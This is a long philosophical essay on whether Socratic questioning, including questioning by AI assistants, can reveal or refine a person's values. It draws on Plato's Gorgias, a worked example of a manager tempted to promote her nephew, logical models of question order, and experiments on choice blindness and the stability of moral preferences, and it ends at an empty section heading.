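# Can questioning one person refine their values beyond their own ideals?

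## What is Socratic questioning, and what would it mean to go beyond a person's own ideals?

Socratic questioning is a way of examining a person's belief by asking what else they believe on related matters and pointing out where their answers conflict. The method goes back to Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who died in 399 BC. Scholars usually call his version the elenchus, from a Greek word meaning "putting to the test" or "refutation" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Socrates (469–399 BC)*, 1998). Socrates claimed no expert knowledge of the questions he raised, so his objections to a person's view had to come from that person's other answers.

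Suppose a manager wants to give a senior post to her nephew, although a colleague with a stronger record has also applied. A questioner asks her what promotions are for, and she says they should go to whoever will do the job best. The questioner asks who that is, and she names the colleague. Her answers now conflict with her plan, even though nobody has told her that favouring relatives is wrong.

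Saying that the questions improved her values could mean either that they brought out what she cared about all along, or that they moved her towards a standard the colleague could accept as well. A questioner might do one without the other.

### One witness

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Socrates argues in turn with Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, Polus, a younger rhetoric teacher, and Callicles, an Athenian starting a political career. Socrates and Polus disagree about whether a person can do wrong and be happy. Polus thinks the answer is obviously yes and gives the example of Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle and cousin and then drowning his seven-year-old brother in a well. Polus finds it absurd to call Archelaus wretched when he has everything he wanted.

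Socrates replies that Polus is arguing as people do in the law courts, where one side wins by producing more witnesses, and more respectable ones. Polus could call the general Nicias and his brothers, or the whole house of Pericles, and they would all take his side, but Socrates would still disagree. He thinks this kind of refutation is worthless for getting at the truth, because a crowd of well-regarded false witnesses can defeat a man who is right. Socrates says he will have achieved nothing unless he can produce Polus himself as his one witness, and that Polus will have achieved nothing unless he wins over Socrates. When Polus tells him to ask anyone in the room, Socrates declines to take a vote. He says he knows how to take one man's vote, and "the many I dismiss".

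Socrates then tells Polus that both of them, and everyone else, think it worse to do wrong than to suffer it. Polus replies that neither he nor anyone else believes this. So Socrates is claiming that Polus already holds the view he is denying, and that questions will bring it out.

Socrates questions Polus, who maintains that suffering wrong is worse than doing it but admits that doing it is more shameful. Polus also agrees that one thing can be more shameful than another only because it involves more pain, more evil, or both. Wrongdoers plainly do not feel more pain than their victims, so doing wrong must involve more evil and is therefore worse than suffering it. Polus says he would not choose the greater evil, and he supposes that nobody would, "by this argument at least". Socrates says that Polus's agreement alone is enough for him.

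The standard is admirable in that it stops the questioner from using the easiest form of pressure, an appeal to how many people disagree, and leaves the person free to hold out against everyone until an argument persuades them. But Socrates concludes from the exchange that neither Polus "nor anyone else in the world" would choose to do wrong rather than suffer it, and Polus's agreement is evidence only of what Polus himself believes. Other people might have answered the same questions differently, and Callicles soon says that he would have.

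### Saying what you believe

Socrates requires people to answer with what they believe, because the person he questions is his only witness and is no use if he isn't telling the truth. Callicles complains that Polus broke this rule without noticing. He says Polus never thought that doing wrong was more shameful than suffering it, but lost the argument because he was too embarrassed to say so in company. Socrates partly agrees, calling both Gorgias and Polus too bashful. He says that anyone testing how another person lives needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness, and he claims to find all three in Callicles.

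Callicles is a worse witness than Polus. He defends the view that pleasure and the good are the same, loses the argument, and then says he had been conceding points in jest. Socrates protests at the deception and begs him, in the name of friendship, not to give "random answers against your conviction". But soon afterwards Callicles says he is agreeing only to finish the argument and entertain Gorgias.

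The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds it surprising that Socrates requires people to say what they believe, since one can check whether a set of statements is consistent without anyone believing them. He cites a passage from another dialogue, the *Protagoras*, in which the sophist Protagoras offers to let a premise stand "if you wish" and Socrates angrily refuses, because he wants to test the two of them and not an "if". According to the survey *Socratic Philosophizing*, the classicist Gregory Vlastos explained the rule by saying that the elenchus has two aims, to find out how every human being ought to live and to find out whether the person answering lives that way. An insincere answer might still serve the general inquiry, but it ruins the examination of the person.

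(Vlastos also described the elenchus as adversarial, and not everyone follows him there. Some of the scholars in the same survey see Socrates as helping the other person to look for knowledge. The sincerity rule makes sense on either picture.)

A person assents when they sincerely agree, in the conversation, to a statement or an inference. Their commitments are the statements they have assented to and not withdrawn. Sincerity can be more or less deep, however. According to Scolnicov's *Socrates on the Unity of the Person*, Socrates thought an opinion was truly a person's own only if they were convinced of it and could fit it together with their other opinions without contradiction. The manager may be sincere when she says that the best candidate should get the post. But if she absorbed the phrase from the staff handbook and has never compared it with what she feels she owes her family, it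 is not yet hers in that fuller sense. Scolnicov thinks the purpose of the elenchus is to rid people of opinions they picked up uncritically, so the examination starts with a frank answer.

### What people say, what they choose and what they would endorse

The manager says she values merit, but she is about to choose her nephew. An observer who trusts her words will conclude that she believes in merit and is giving in to temptation. One who trusts her behaviour will conclude that she values family and talks about merit because managers do. Neither has enough evidence, because what people say is influenced by the company they are in, as Polus's answers may have been, and their choices are also affected by habit, haste and the wish to avoid an argument with a sister.

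Plato raises a version of this problem in the same dialogue, when Socrates tells Polus that orators and despots do whatever they think fit but not what they wish. Polus calls this monstrous. Socrates explains that patients swallow bitter medicine because they wish for health, and merchants face the dangers of a voyage because they wish for wealth. They do not wish for the medicine or the danger itself. If a despot has someone killed because he expects to benefit, and the killing in fact harms him, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wished.

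The distinction between choosing a thing and wanting what it is for is useful, but Socrates uses it to support a much larger thesis, that everyone desires the good. Scholars dispute what this thesis means. Wolfsdorf (2020) describes the reading that prevailed for much of the twentieth century, in which a person's true self desires the real good, whatever the person thinks they want. Kevin McTighe challenged that reading in 1984. It would be dangerous for a questioner to adopt it, because they could dismiss any answer as coming from the person's false self.

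A more modest idea, that of a reflectively endorsed value, keeps the authority with the person. It is a value that a person would still hold after considering the relevant facts, its conflicts with their other values, and how they came to hold it. For the manager, the facts include how far apart the two candidates are and how the rest of her team will see the decision. Her loyalty to her family conflicts with fairness to her staff. Perhaps she came to value that loyalty so highly because her sister paid for her studies, and she has felt in debt ever since. After considering all this, she might stand by merit and find some other way to help her nephew, or she might decide that "the best person for the job" was only ever a slogan to her. We can't tell which from the definition, or from what she has said and chosen so far, because the answer depends on what she would think after reflection she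 has not yet done.

### Own ideals and shared norms

A person's own ideals are the standards by which they already judge their own conduct, even if they have never stated them. These standards tend to show in shame, excuses and concealment. If the manager plans to leave the family connection out of her memo to the director, she may believe the appointment is wrong by her own standards, or she may fear getting caught. A questioner would have to find out which. A person may also lose confidence in an ideal after reflecting on it. Someone who judges herself by whether she has repaid every family favour may think less of that standard once she sees where she got it.

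Plato's Socrates highly values this kind of inner agreement. He warns Callicles that unless Callicles can refute the argument about wrongdoing, he will be at odds with himself for the rest of his life. Socrates says he would rather have most people disagree with him than disagree with himself. This is an ideal of integrity, and it involves other people only as people who may disagree with him.

A shared norm is a standard that everyone it affects could accept, not only the person answering the questions. For the promotion, those people are the nephew, the passed-over colleague and everyone else on the team who may one day apply for something. A rule that managers take no part in decisions about their own relatives is a plausible candidate. The colleague has little reason to accept a rule that each manager may favour whom she likes, so that rule is a poor candidate.

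Shared norms differ from popular opinions, because even a large majority can leave out the very people who are harmed. Polus could have filled a courtroom with people who envied Archelaus, but the boy in the well would not have been among them. To that extent Socrates was right to distrust a show of hands, but calling a single witness doesn't include the missing people either.

Much of the appeal of Socratic questioning rests on two claims. The first is that it can reveal the values a person endorses on reflection. The second is that it can refine a person's values towards shared norms, where refinement means a change that the person accepts for reasons they would still accept on learning how the change came about. The first claim could be true even if the second were false. The manager might put family before everything even after the fullest reflection, and good questions would simply make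 that plain. A questioner might also shame her into fairness, as Callicles thought Socrates had shamed Polus. The result would look like refinement to the colleague, but it would not be refinement if the manager would disown the change on seeing how the questioner had produced it.

### Three meanings of "beyond"

Davidson opens his essay by suggesting that the main point of philosophising may be to examine, clarify and reconcile the convictions we begin with, or it may be a search that could lead to knowledge or values "not in sight at the start". He thinks the first aim is worthwhile but promises only consistency, and a person can be consistent and mistaken. The second raises the problem of how we would recognise what we were searching for, "since the only standards we can use are our own".

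Going beyond a person's own ideals can mean drawing out what their statements imply but they have not said. The manager has said that the best candidate should get the post and that the colleague is the best candidate. It follows that the colleague should get it, though she has not said so and may not like hearing it. Socrates claims to do this with Polus, and it belongs with Davidson's tidying. If it works, the person learns something about their own position.

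It can also mean going beyond the person's present commitments, to something they come to accept for new reasons. Suppose the manager realizes during the conversation that two good people left the team after an earlier appointment of this kind, two events she had never connected. She decides that someone else should handle any future application from a relative. Nothing she had said before committed her to that rule. She accepts it because of something she now knows and cares about, which is closer to Davidson's values not in sight at the start. Socrates seems to hope for a change of this depth in Callicles, who says near the end that the argument seems right but that he does not quite believe it. Socrates answers that Callicles will believe it if they examine the same questions more often and better. The dialogue leaves open whether Callicles would then be uncovering an old belief or acquiring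 a new one.

Finally, it can mean reaching a standard that others could accept, whether or not this person does. Suppose the manager resolves the conflict in her answers by giving up merit. She now says that posts are favours and that everyone should look after their own. Her commitments are more consistent than they were at the start, but she has moved further from anything the colleague could accept. The same questions might have led another manager to a rule that the whole team would welcome. In each conversation the questioner would have one person's honest agreement, which alone could not show whether others could accept the outcome.

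AI assistants make this a practical matter because people now consult them about their work and private lives, and each conversation has only one user. Socrates had listeners who could step in. Callicles objected to the concession that lost Polus the argument, and Gorgias broke in when Callicles tried to stop answering. When the manager asks an assistant to help her word the promotion memo, the colleague is not there to object. The assistant has only her account of the candidates and her agreement with its suggestions. It may also be having similar conversations with thousands of other managers, none of whom can hear the others.

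## How does questioning work when the person's own assent is the only test?

The questioner relied only on what the manager said to find a conflict between her answers and her plan. Going through a single round of questions step by step shows how such a conflict arises and what the person can do about it.

### One round

Vlastos set out the steps in 1983, and *Socratic Philosophizing* follows the long debate his account started. The person asserts something, p, as their own opinion. The questioner gets them to agree to other statements, q and r, that bear on the same matter. The questioner then argues that q and r together imply not-p, and the person agrees.

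In Plato's *Charmides*, for example, Charmides proposes that sound-mindedness, a virtue also translated as temperance, is restraint. Under questioning, he agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't. The two therefore can't be the same, so he and Socrates drop the definition.

But Charmides could have kept his definition by saying that restraint is always a fine thing, or that sound-mindedness sometimes isn't. He had agreed to both premises without being given a reason to believe either. Vlastos saw this difficulty clearly, although he took Socrates to claim that he had proved the interlocutor's thesis false, and scholars have argued about that claim ever since.

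A person can accept or reject each of three statements, p, q and r, which makes eight combinations. The argument rules out only the one in which all three are accepted. A person who wants to give up as little as possible can therefore reject any one of the three and keep the other two. Socrates always concludes that p should be rejected, but the same argument supports rejecting q or r equally well.

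Hugh Benson, one of the scholars in the survey, reaches a similar result from the rules of the conversation. Under the sincerity rule, the person must believe every statement in the argument, including p. They must also be able to follow the reasoning. Someone who meets both conditions ends the round believing p and seeing that their other beliefs imply not-p. Benson concludes that the questioner can persuade them only that their beliefs are contradictory. This seems right, and it means the person decides what happens next.

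### The manager's repairs

The manager's three statements are these:

- p: I should promote my nephew.
- q: Promotions go to the best performer.
- r: My nephew is not the best performer.

If q is a rule about what managers should do, she can't keep all three. A repair is her way of removing the tension, and most questioners would hope she does it by giving up p and offering the post to her colleague.

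She might instead give up r and say that her nephew is the best performer. The firm's records might settle that, but a questioner who relies on her assent can't check them. The questioner can ask how she rated the two candidates last year. If she says she rated the colleague higher, she has a new conflict, but she can avoid it by saying that the appraisals always underrated her nephew. This is probably the most worrying repair, because she comes away believing that she is promoting on merit.

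Or she might give up q. She says that she can give the post to whomever she likes, and that family comes first. When the questioner asks whether she minds that the team will do worse, she says she does, but thinks the loss is worth it. She also says, when asked, that she would tell the director so openly. The questioner could keep looking for another belief of hers that conflicts with this, but there may be none. She has answered sincerely and made her views consistent by accepting nepotism.

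She could also make a less drastic repair by qualifying q, so that promotions go to the best performer unless a close relative needs the job. The nephew still gets the post, but she keeps the merit rule for every other appointment. Or she could deny that there is a conflict. Perhaps by "best performer" she meant the person who would do best in the senior post, whereas r was about last year's results. That could be an evasion, or the questioner could have created the apparent conflict by using one phrase in two senses. Only she can say which, and she may not be sure.

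### A qualified right to life

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, imagine a speaker who resolves a tension by qualifying a principle. The paper proposes research, and they wrote both sides of the conversation, so the example illustrates how such an exchange could go but is not evidence of how real users would respond.

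The speaker tells SocrAPP, an invented "Socratic" chatbot, that abortion should be illegal. When it asks why, she says abortion ends a life early. SocrAPP replies "So?", and she states the principle she was relying on, that all humans have a right to life. In one continuation, SocrAPP asks about the death penalty, and she says she supports it. SocrAPP points out the contradiction, and she amends her principle to exclude those who take the life of another.

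The amendment lets her keep both opinions, but she could also have removed the contradiction by turning against the death penalty. It is hard to tell from the exchange whether she has found a better statement of what she always believed or has only made her opinions consistent. More questions would help. A driver who accidentally kills a pedestrian has taken a life, and so has a soldier who kills in war. If she thinks they both still have the right to life, the amended principle conflicts with another of her beliefs, and she has to revise one of them.

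In the main version of the dialogue, SocrAPP instead asks about a woman's right to choose, which the speaker has not mentioned. She answers that the right to life takes precedence, and SocrAPP asks why. Under the rules that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues have in mind, her original claim then no longer stands until she can justify ranking the two rights this way. Later SocrAPP offers her studies which found that giving women in developing countries the right to choose reduces poverty.

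The death penalty question relied only on her own commitments, but these later moves bring in outside considerations, such as the right to choose, which she could reject without contradicting herself. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the AI to make both kinds of move. They say its role is to explore the possible ethical positions with the user, not to persuade her of one, though whoever selects the studies will have some influence on what she concludes.

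### Storing only the inferences a person accepts

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a working program in which a language model questions a human expert. The expert's position consists of the statements they assert, called commitments, and the statements they reject, called denials. A tension is a claim by the model that some of these commitments and denials are incoherent together. Suppose the manager asserts that promotions go to the best performer and that her nephew isn't the best performer, but denies that she should pass him over. The model could propose that it is incoherent to assert the first two statements while denying the third.

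The expert can respond by retracting a statement, refining it or contesting the tension. If they retract or refine, the program treats the tension as accepted and stores it as an inference that the expert endorses. If they contest it, the program removes it from the list of open tensions and stores no inference, but the dialogue history still records the objection. Allen relies on this rule to contain the model's mistakes, because a false alarm that the expert contests takes up one turn of conversation and adds no inference.

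The stored inference is only that certain statements don't go together. It would be the same for the manager who gives up the nephew and the manager who gives up merit, although their remaining commitments would differ. Allen's formal definitions therefore match the informal logic of the elenchus quite closely, since in both, accepting a tension does not determine which statement was mistaken.

The program assumes without asking that it is incoherent to assert and deny the same sentence. Allen regards accepting this as a condition of taking part in the dialogue, since no tension could be found in the views of someone who rejected it. Everything else depends on the expert's agreement, even whether inferences chain together. In ordinary logic, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, but this need not hold for the inferences an expert accepts in Allen's system. The manager might accept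 that promoting on merit means passing over her nephew, and that passing him over means letting her sister down. The program would not conclude that promoting on merit means letting her sister down unless the manager accepted that too.

The logic also lets a new premise defeat an earlier inference. If the colleague withdraws her application, the manager can still believe in merit without having a reason to pass over her nephew. This suits moral principles, because people usually hold them with exceptions they haven't listed.

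Allen demonstrated the program in a single session on PROV-O, a World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary for recording where data came from and who handled it. The expert had co-edited the family of standards that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from a 350-word passage of the specification and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had accepted nine inferences and had 19 commitments and no open tensions. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that other researchers had identified from the working group's emails, issue reports and teleconferences.

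The result is promising for a small test, but Allen calls the study "illustrative rather than evaluative". The expert already knew the disputes, so the session could show that the program organizes what someone knows, but it could not show that the program reveals anything new to them. Allen also did not test whether a second expert would have produced a similar record.

It also differs greatly from questioning someone about her values. The expert withdrew one commitment during the session after remembering that another document in the standard went further. The manager has no such document to consult about what she owes her family. A co-editor of a specification is also likely to tell the model when it is wrong, whereas someone unsure of her own values may accept a tension because the model sounds confident. Requiring the person's acceptance therefore protects only people who are prepared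 to contest a tension.

### Tensions the questioner misses

A person can reject a tension that the model flags wrongly, but they can't respond to one it never raises. Allen acknowledges that the program has no remedy for tensions the model misses. These gaps may be systematic, and neither the model nor the expert would detect them.

Some language models have missed even blatant contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which models received contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on an imaginary map. The models could either infer how two objects were related or point out the inconsistency. Over 380 samples, GPT-4o pointed it out 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58%, and o4-mini, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, 99%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the low scores are weak evidence about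 the best current systems.

These results may apply more to smaller models that people run themselves. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models whose weights anyone can download. In one part of the test, the premises were inconsistent, and the models had to notice this instead of answering true or false. Models that coped with long chains of reasoning and many distractions often missed the inconsistency. The larger reasoning models did better but were still far from reliable. Four of five small reasoning models were also better at detecting a contradiction near the end of the text than near the beginning. If the same thing happens in conversation, a model might overlook a conflict with something the manager said in her first few sentences, which could well be the frankest thing she said.

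Neither test involved values, and values are probably harder. In the map test, every statement needed for the contradiction was on the page. But when the manager says that she values merit and that family comes first, she hasn't contradicted herself until the questioner comes up with a case in which she can't have both.

In the PROV-O session, Allen could compare the model's challenges with an independent list of problems. Nobody has such a list for the manager. A questioner might be quick to notice where her family loyalty conflicts with fairness at work, but slow to notice where her ideas about work conflict with being a decent aunt. She would accept each tension and make each repair honestly, and still end up with values that favour work over family, because the questions challenged only her family loyalty. The transcript would not reveal this bias, since it would contain only the questions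 the questioner thought to ask.

### How many consistent end points?

Suppose, however, that the questioner misses nothing. One might hope that after enough rounds the person's answers would settle into a single consistent set of values. Logic gives no such guarantee. Imagine that the manager has three other conflicts besides the one about the promotion:

- She should tell the director about any relative on a shortlist. Her nephew is on the shortlist. She should keep quiet about him.
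- Anyone who misses a deadline should get a written warning. Her best analyst missed a deadline. He should not get a warning.
- She should lend her sister money whenever her sister asks. Her sister has asked for the deposit on a flat. She should not lend it.

Each conflict has three statements, and giving up any one of them resolves the conflict. If the manager's choice in one conflict has no bearing on the others, two conflicts have 3 × 3 = 9 possible outcomes, and k conflicts have 3^k. Her four conflicts therefore leave 81 consistent end points, and ten would leave 59,049. In each of the 81, she has kept eight of her original twelve commitments. She could have reached any of these end points by answering sincerely and agreeing to every step.

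Logic permits all 81 end points, but the manager would find many of them absurd. She is unlikely to deny, for example, that her sister asked for the money. Each conflict contains one statement that is more or less a matter of fact. If she keeps all of those, she has two choices per conflict, which leaves 16 end points. The number falls further when two conflicts share a commitment. Giving it up removes both, so those two conflicts lead to five end points instead of nine, as long as she never gives up more than she has to. Qualifications raise the number again, because there are many ways to write an exception into a rule.

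Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles support one another. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) use the term "choice points" for moments when an intuition about a case conflicts with a principle and the person has to decide how to respond. The person can ignore the intuition, change the principle, change how strictly they apply it, or postpone the case. Two people could start with the same principle and consider the same cases, yet one could ignore an intuition where the other changes the principle, and both would be using the method correctly. The choice might make no difference in the long run, or it might permanently prevent a person from reaching some equilibria.

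The questioning may never settle. If the manager only ever gives commitments up, she must eventually stop, because she has a finite number of them. But people also restore commitments they have dropped. She might drop the merit rule after a call from her sister and restore it after lunch with her colleague. Baumgaertner and Lassiter wanted the simulated reasoners in their computer model to reach equilibrium every time, and they had to design the rules to ensure it. A reasoner never reopens a case it has settled, and it considers a postponed case only once more, without the intuition that caused the trouble. Real people aren't restricted in this way. A 2013 comment in the online discussion *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests that some people's conclusions might keep changing as they go back over old arguments, a conjecture that is at least logically possible.

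### The order of the questions

If several end points are open to the manager, the one she reaches may depend on how strongly she holds each commitment. It may also depend on the order in which the questioner brings them up.

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, the political theorist List (2002) worked out how this can happen. In his model, an agent, who may be one person or a group, considers a series of statements one at a time and is initially inclined to accept or reject each one taken by itself. If the statements the agent has already accepted settle the matter, the agent follows them, even against that inclination. Otherwise the agent follows the inclination. List calls this rule "priority to the past".

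The manager is initially inclined to accept three statements: promotions should go to the best performer, her nephew is not the best performer, and she should promote him. These are inconsistent, so if she keeps her earlier answers, she must reject whichever statement she is asked about last. If the questioner asks what promotions are for and then how good her nephew is, she accepts the first two statements and must conclude that she should not promote him. If the questioner asks whether she should promote him and then whether he is the best performer, she answers yes and then no, and must reject the merit rule. If the question about his abilities comes last, after she has accepted both the promotion and the merit rule, she must conclude that he is the best performer.

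She has the same inclinations in all three conversations and makes no mistake in logic, but each time she gives up whichever statement comes last. A questioner who knew this about her could lead her to any of the 81 end points by choosing which statement comes last in each of her four conflicts. List makes the general point that whoever sets the order can influence the outcome without changing the agent's attitudes.

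List also proves that asking questions in different orders can lead an agent to contradictory conclusions if and only if the agent's initial attitudes violate a consistency condition. If the attitudes are consistent but the agent hasn't accepted everything that follows from them, different orders can still produce different conclusions, though not contradictory ones. Order makes no difference to someone whose attitudes are consistent and complete in this sense, but a Socratic questioner would find no tension to work with in such a person. When the questioner can find a tension, the person's conclusions can depend on the order of the questions.

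How far this applies to real conversations depends on whether people give priority to their earlier answers. List thinks the rule is most plausible where going back on an earlier decision would be costly or would damage one's credibility, and a person who has just said something aloud to a questioner may feel a little of that pressure. But the people in Plato's dialogues tend to state p first, then agree to q and r, and then give up p. Vlastos explained this by arguing that Socrates chose premises so reasonable, and so well entrenched in the other person's beliefs, that nobody would go back on them to save a thesis. So the order of the questions can matter a great deal, but it doesn't always favour the earliest answer.

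Under List's model, the person also has a reason to be less than frank. If the manager can see where "What are promotions for?" is leading, she can protect her nephew by answering that they are for all sorts of things. That would break Socrates' rule about saying what one believes, but the questioner might never find out. If she is sincere, the questioner can at least check whether order matters by repeating the questions on another day from a different starting point. If she gives up the merit rule in one conversation and her nephew's promotion in the next, she has assented to both conclusions, and the questioner would have no grounds for treating either as her settled view.

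## Does assent show what a person would endorse on reflection?

Suppose the order of the questions makes no difference to the manager. In both conversations she says that promotions should go to the best performer, admits that her nephew isn't that person, and decides to pass him over. Her assent is good evidence that she would endorse the decision on reflection only if it meets four conditions. She has to mean what she says. She should give the same answer next week if nothing relevant has changed. She should also give it after learning facts she didn't have at the time, such as how her team would react. And her answer should fit what she does, unless something explains why it doesn't.

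Sincerity seems the easiest of these to secure, since Socrates simply asked for it. But people can sincerely agree with something they rejected a few minutes earlier, so sincere assent may not show what they would endorse on reflection.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to fill in a short survey on moral questions. About half rated twelve general principles, for example that a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The others rated twelve issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Both groups rated their agreement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

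The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to a stronger patch of glue and came off, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now found their mark of strong agreement next to a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain their answers to three statements, two of them reversed, and summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?"

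Participants noticed about 40% of the reversals at once, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. In a few more cases, they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. They accepted the rest, slightly more than half of all the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Failing to notice that someone has switched your choice is called choice blindness.

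Someone might let a reversal pass out of politeness or boredom, so Hall and colleagues also examined how people defended the answers. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and judged which position each speaker took. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People who described their moral opinions as strong in general caught no more reversals than anyone else. People who had rated the particular statement more extremely did catch more, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

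It is reasonable to trust one's own marks on a form, so people's failure to notice the reversed answers is easier to explain than how readily they found reasons for them. They seem to have believed what they were saying. They weren't lying, as Callicles was when he conceded points in jest, or too embarrassed to disagree, as he thought Polus had been. Socrates' rule against hiding one's opinions doesn't exclude someone who adopts a new opinion while explaining it.

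Questioners often restate people's answers, and they risk getting agreement to something the person didn't say. If the manager says that she tries to keep family out of work, and an assistant replies, "So you think family should never count at work", she may accept the stronger version and go on to defend it.

Researchers have since found choice blindness in many other kinds of choice. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in earlier experiments came to like the substituted option more within seconds. Wu (2026), in the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on the kind of judgement that AI developers collect to train chatbots. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Four times each, they then saw the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and had to justify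 it. They failed to report 91% of the swaps.

That figure is much higher than the one for moral opinions, which makes sense, since few people care which of two chatbots better explains, for example, why Lucifer is called the morning star. Wu also found signs that the original choice persisted. Some justifications fitted the answer the person had really picked, although the other one was on the screen, and nine people who hadn't reported any swaps could describe the trick afterwards. So a person who doesn't object may still hold their earlier view, and the questioner can't tell this from their silence.

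### The same question on another day

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's answers stay the same when nobody tampers with them. Participants chose online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis covers the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

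Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched their more common choice, so it can't fall below 50%. For three easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, average stability was about 99%. For three controversial pairs it was between 86% and 88%, so roughly one answer in seven or eight differed from the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

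Even an 86% stability rate limits how much we can learn from a single session. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and her answers on different days are independent, the chance that two sessions disagree is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

Asking whether she is sure wouldn't help much. After each choice in this study, a window showed people which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even for the controversial pairs, yet they quite often chose the other patient when they saw the same pair on another day.

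Carelessness doesn't seem to be why people changed their answers. They took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, as one would expect if they were torn. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's choice tended to be (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability for the controversial pairs). Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case they changed their answer without changing their values.

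They then fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs. Two models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people about 73%. Fitting the models introduces errors of its own, so even the models of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules perfectly agreed only 89% of the time. Still, it is surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

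Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one session can be enough if the answer is clear to the person or if 80–90% stability is acceptable. For difficult questions with serious consequences, they recommend asking again on other days. Socratic questioning mostly deals with questions of the second kind, because the questioner looks for cases where two of a person's commitments conflict, and these are likely to be close calls on which people waver.

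*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found a similar result. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and they changed their answer to a repeated kidney question 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. These changes complicate the use of stability as a test of endorsement. If a person answers differently because she is tired, the change tells us little about her values, but if she has thought further and noticed something she missed, her new answer may be closer to what she would endorse. Some participants appeared to rely on fewer details over time, while others varied without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow only the changes that come from reflection, but they acknowledge that a record of choices is poor evidence of which changes those are.

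(These participants had nothing at stake. The manager has a sister to face at Christmas, which might make her answers steadier or might make them depend on when they last spoke.)

### What happens when the questioner asks why

An interview shows the reasons for a change of mind better than a list of choices does. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which used similar kidney cases, four participants changed their minds about whether some detail of a patient mattered while talking it through. Two of them changed their view of a patient's dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another four said they needed more information to reach a firm judgement, and that this information might change their first one.

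The numbers are small, but asking "Why?" can apparently change the answer it is meant to explain. That isn't necessarily a fault, because if the manager drops a view as soon as she tries to give a reason for it, she probably wouldn't have endorsed it on reflection. But the four who wanted more information show that a considered answer can still be far from an informed one. Those four knew what they were missing, whereas the manager may not know that two people left the team after the last appointment of this kind. If she doesn't, she can't ask about it, and a questioner who relies entirely on her answers can't tell her.

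### What a reflective dialogue can predict

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether dialogue captures someone's values better than simple feedback does. Of the 30 people they recruited from the University of Waterloo, 21 judged whether a character in a simple computer game was behaving "respectfully" as it collected apples on a grid shared with three others. Each person first commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour they were judging by, suggested others, and asked them to explain why these features did or did not matter. Finally, it asked about an example for which its prediction of their judgment was uncertain. The other nine went through the same process with dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to harm one group or another.

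Afterwards, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and a language model given the transcript of their dialogue predicted 20 of the labels. In the apple game its accuracy was 68%, with "respectful" and "disrespectful" cases weighted equally. A version given the person's comments on examples, but no reflective dialogue, scored 59%. In the car study the scores were 65% and 53%. The gains of 9 and 12 percentage points are encouraging, but guessing would score about 50%, and the car study had only nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

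The model was predicting labels that people gave right after the dialogue. Blair and colleagues didn't ask them again a week later, and a model can predict such labels without identifying anything the person would endorse on reflection. In the car study, a small neural network given 30 of a person's own labels reached 79% without any dialogue or reflection, though it needed more examples. A good enough model of the manager might correctly predict both that she will promote her nephew and that she will feel bad about it for years.

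Another problem is that the dialogue may have changed participants' values. In interviews afterwards, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise what they meant by respect. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But if a questioner suggests a rule and the person adopts it and applies it to the next 50 cases, predictions based on the conversation will improve whether or not the rule fit the person's values beforehand. The accuracy figures therefore can't show whether it did.

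### Recognising oneself in an AI's account

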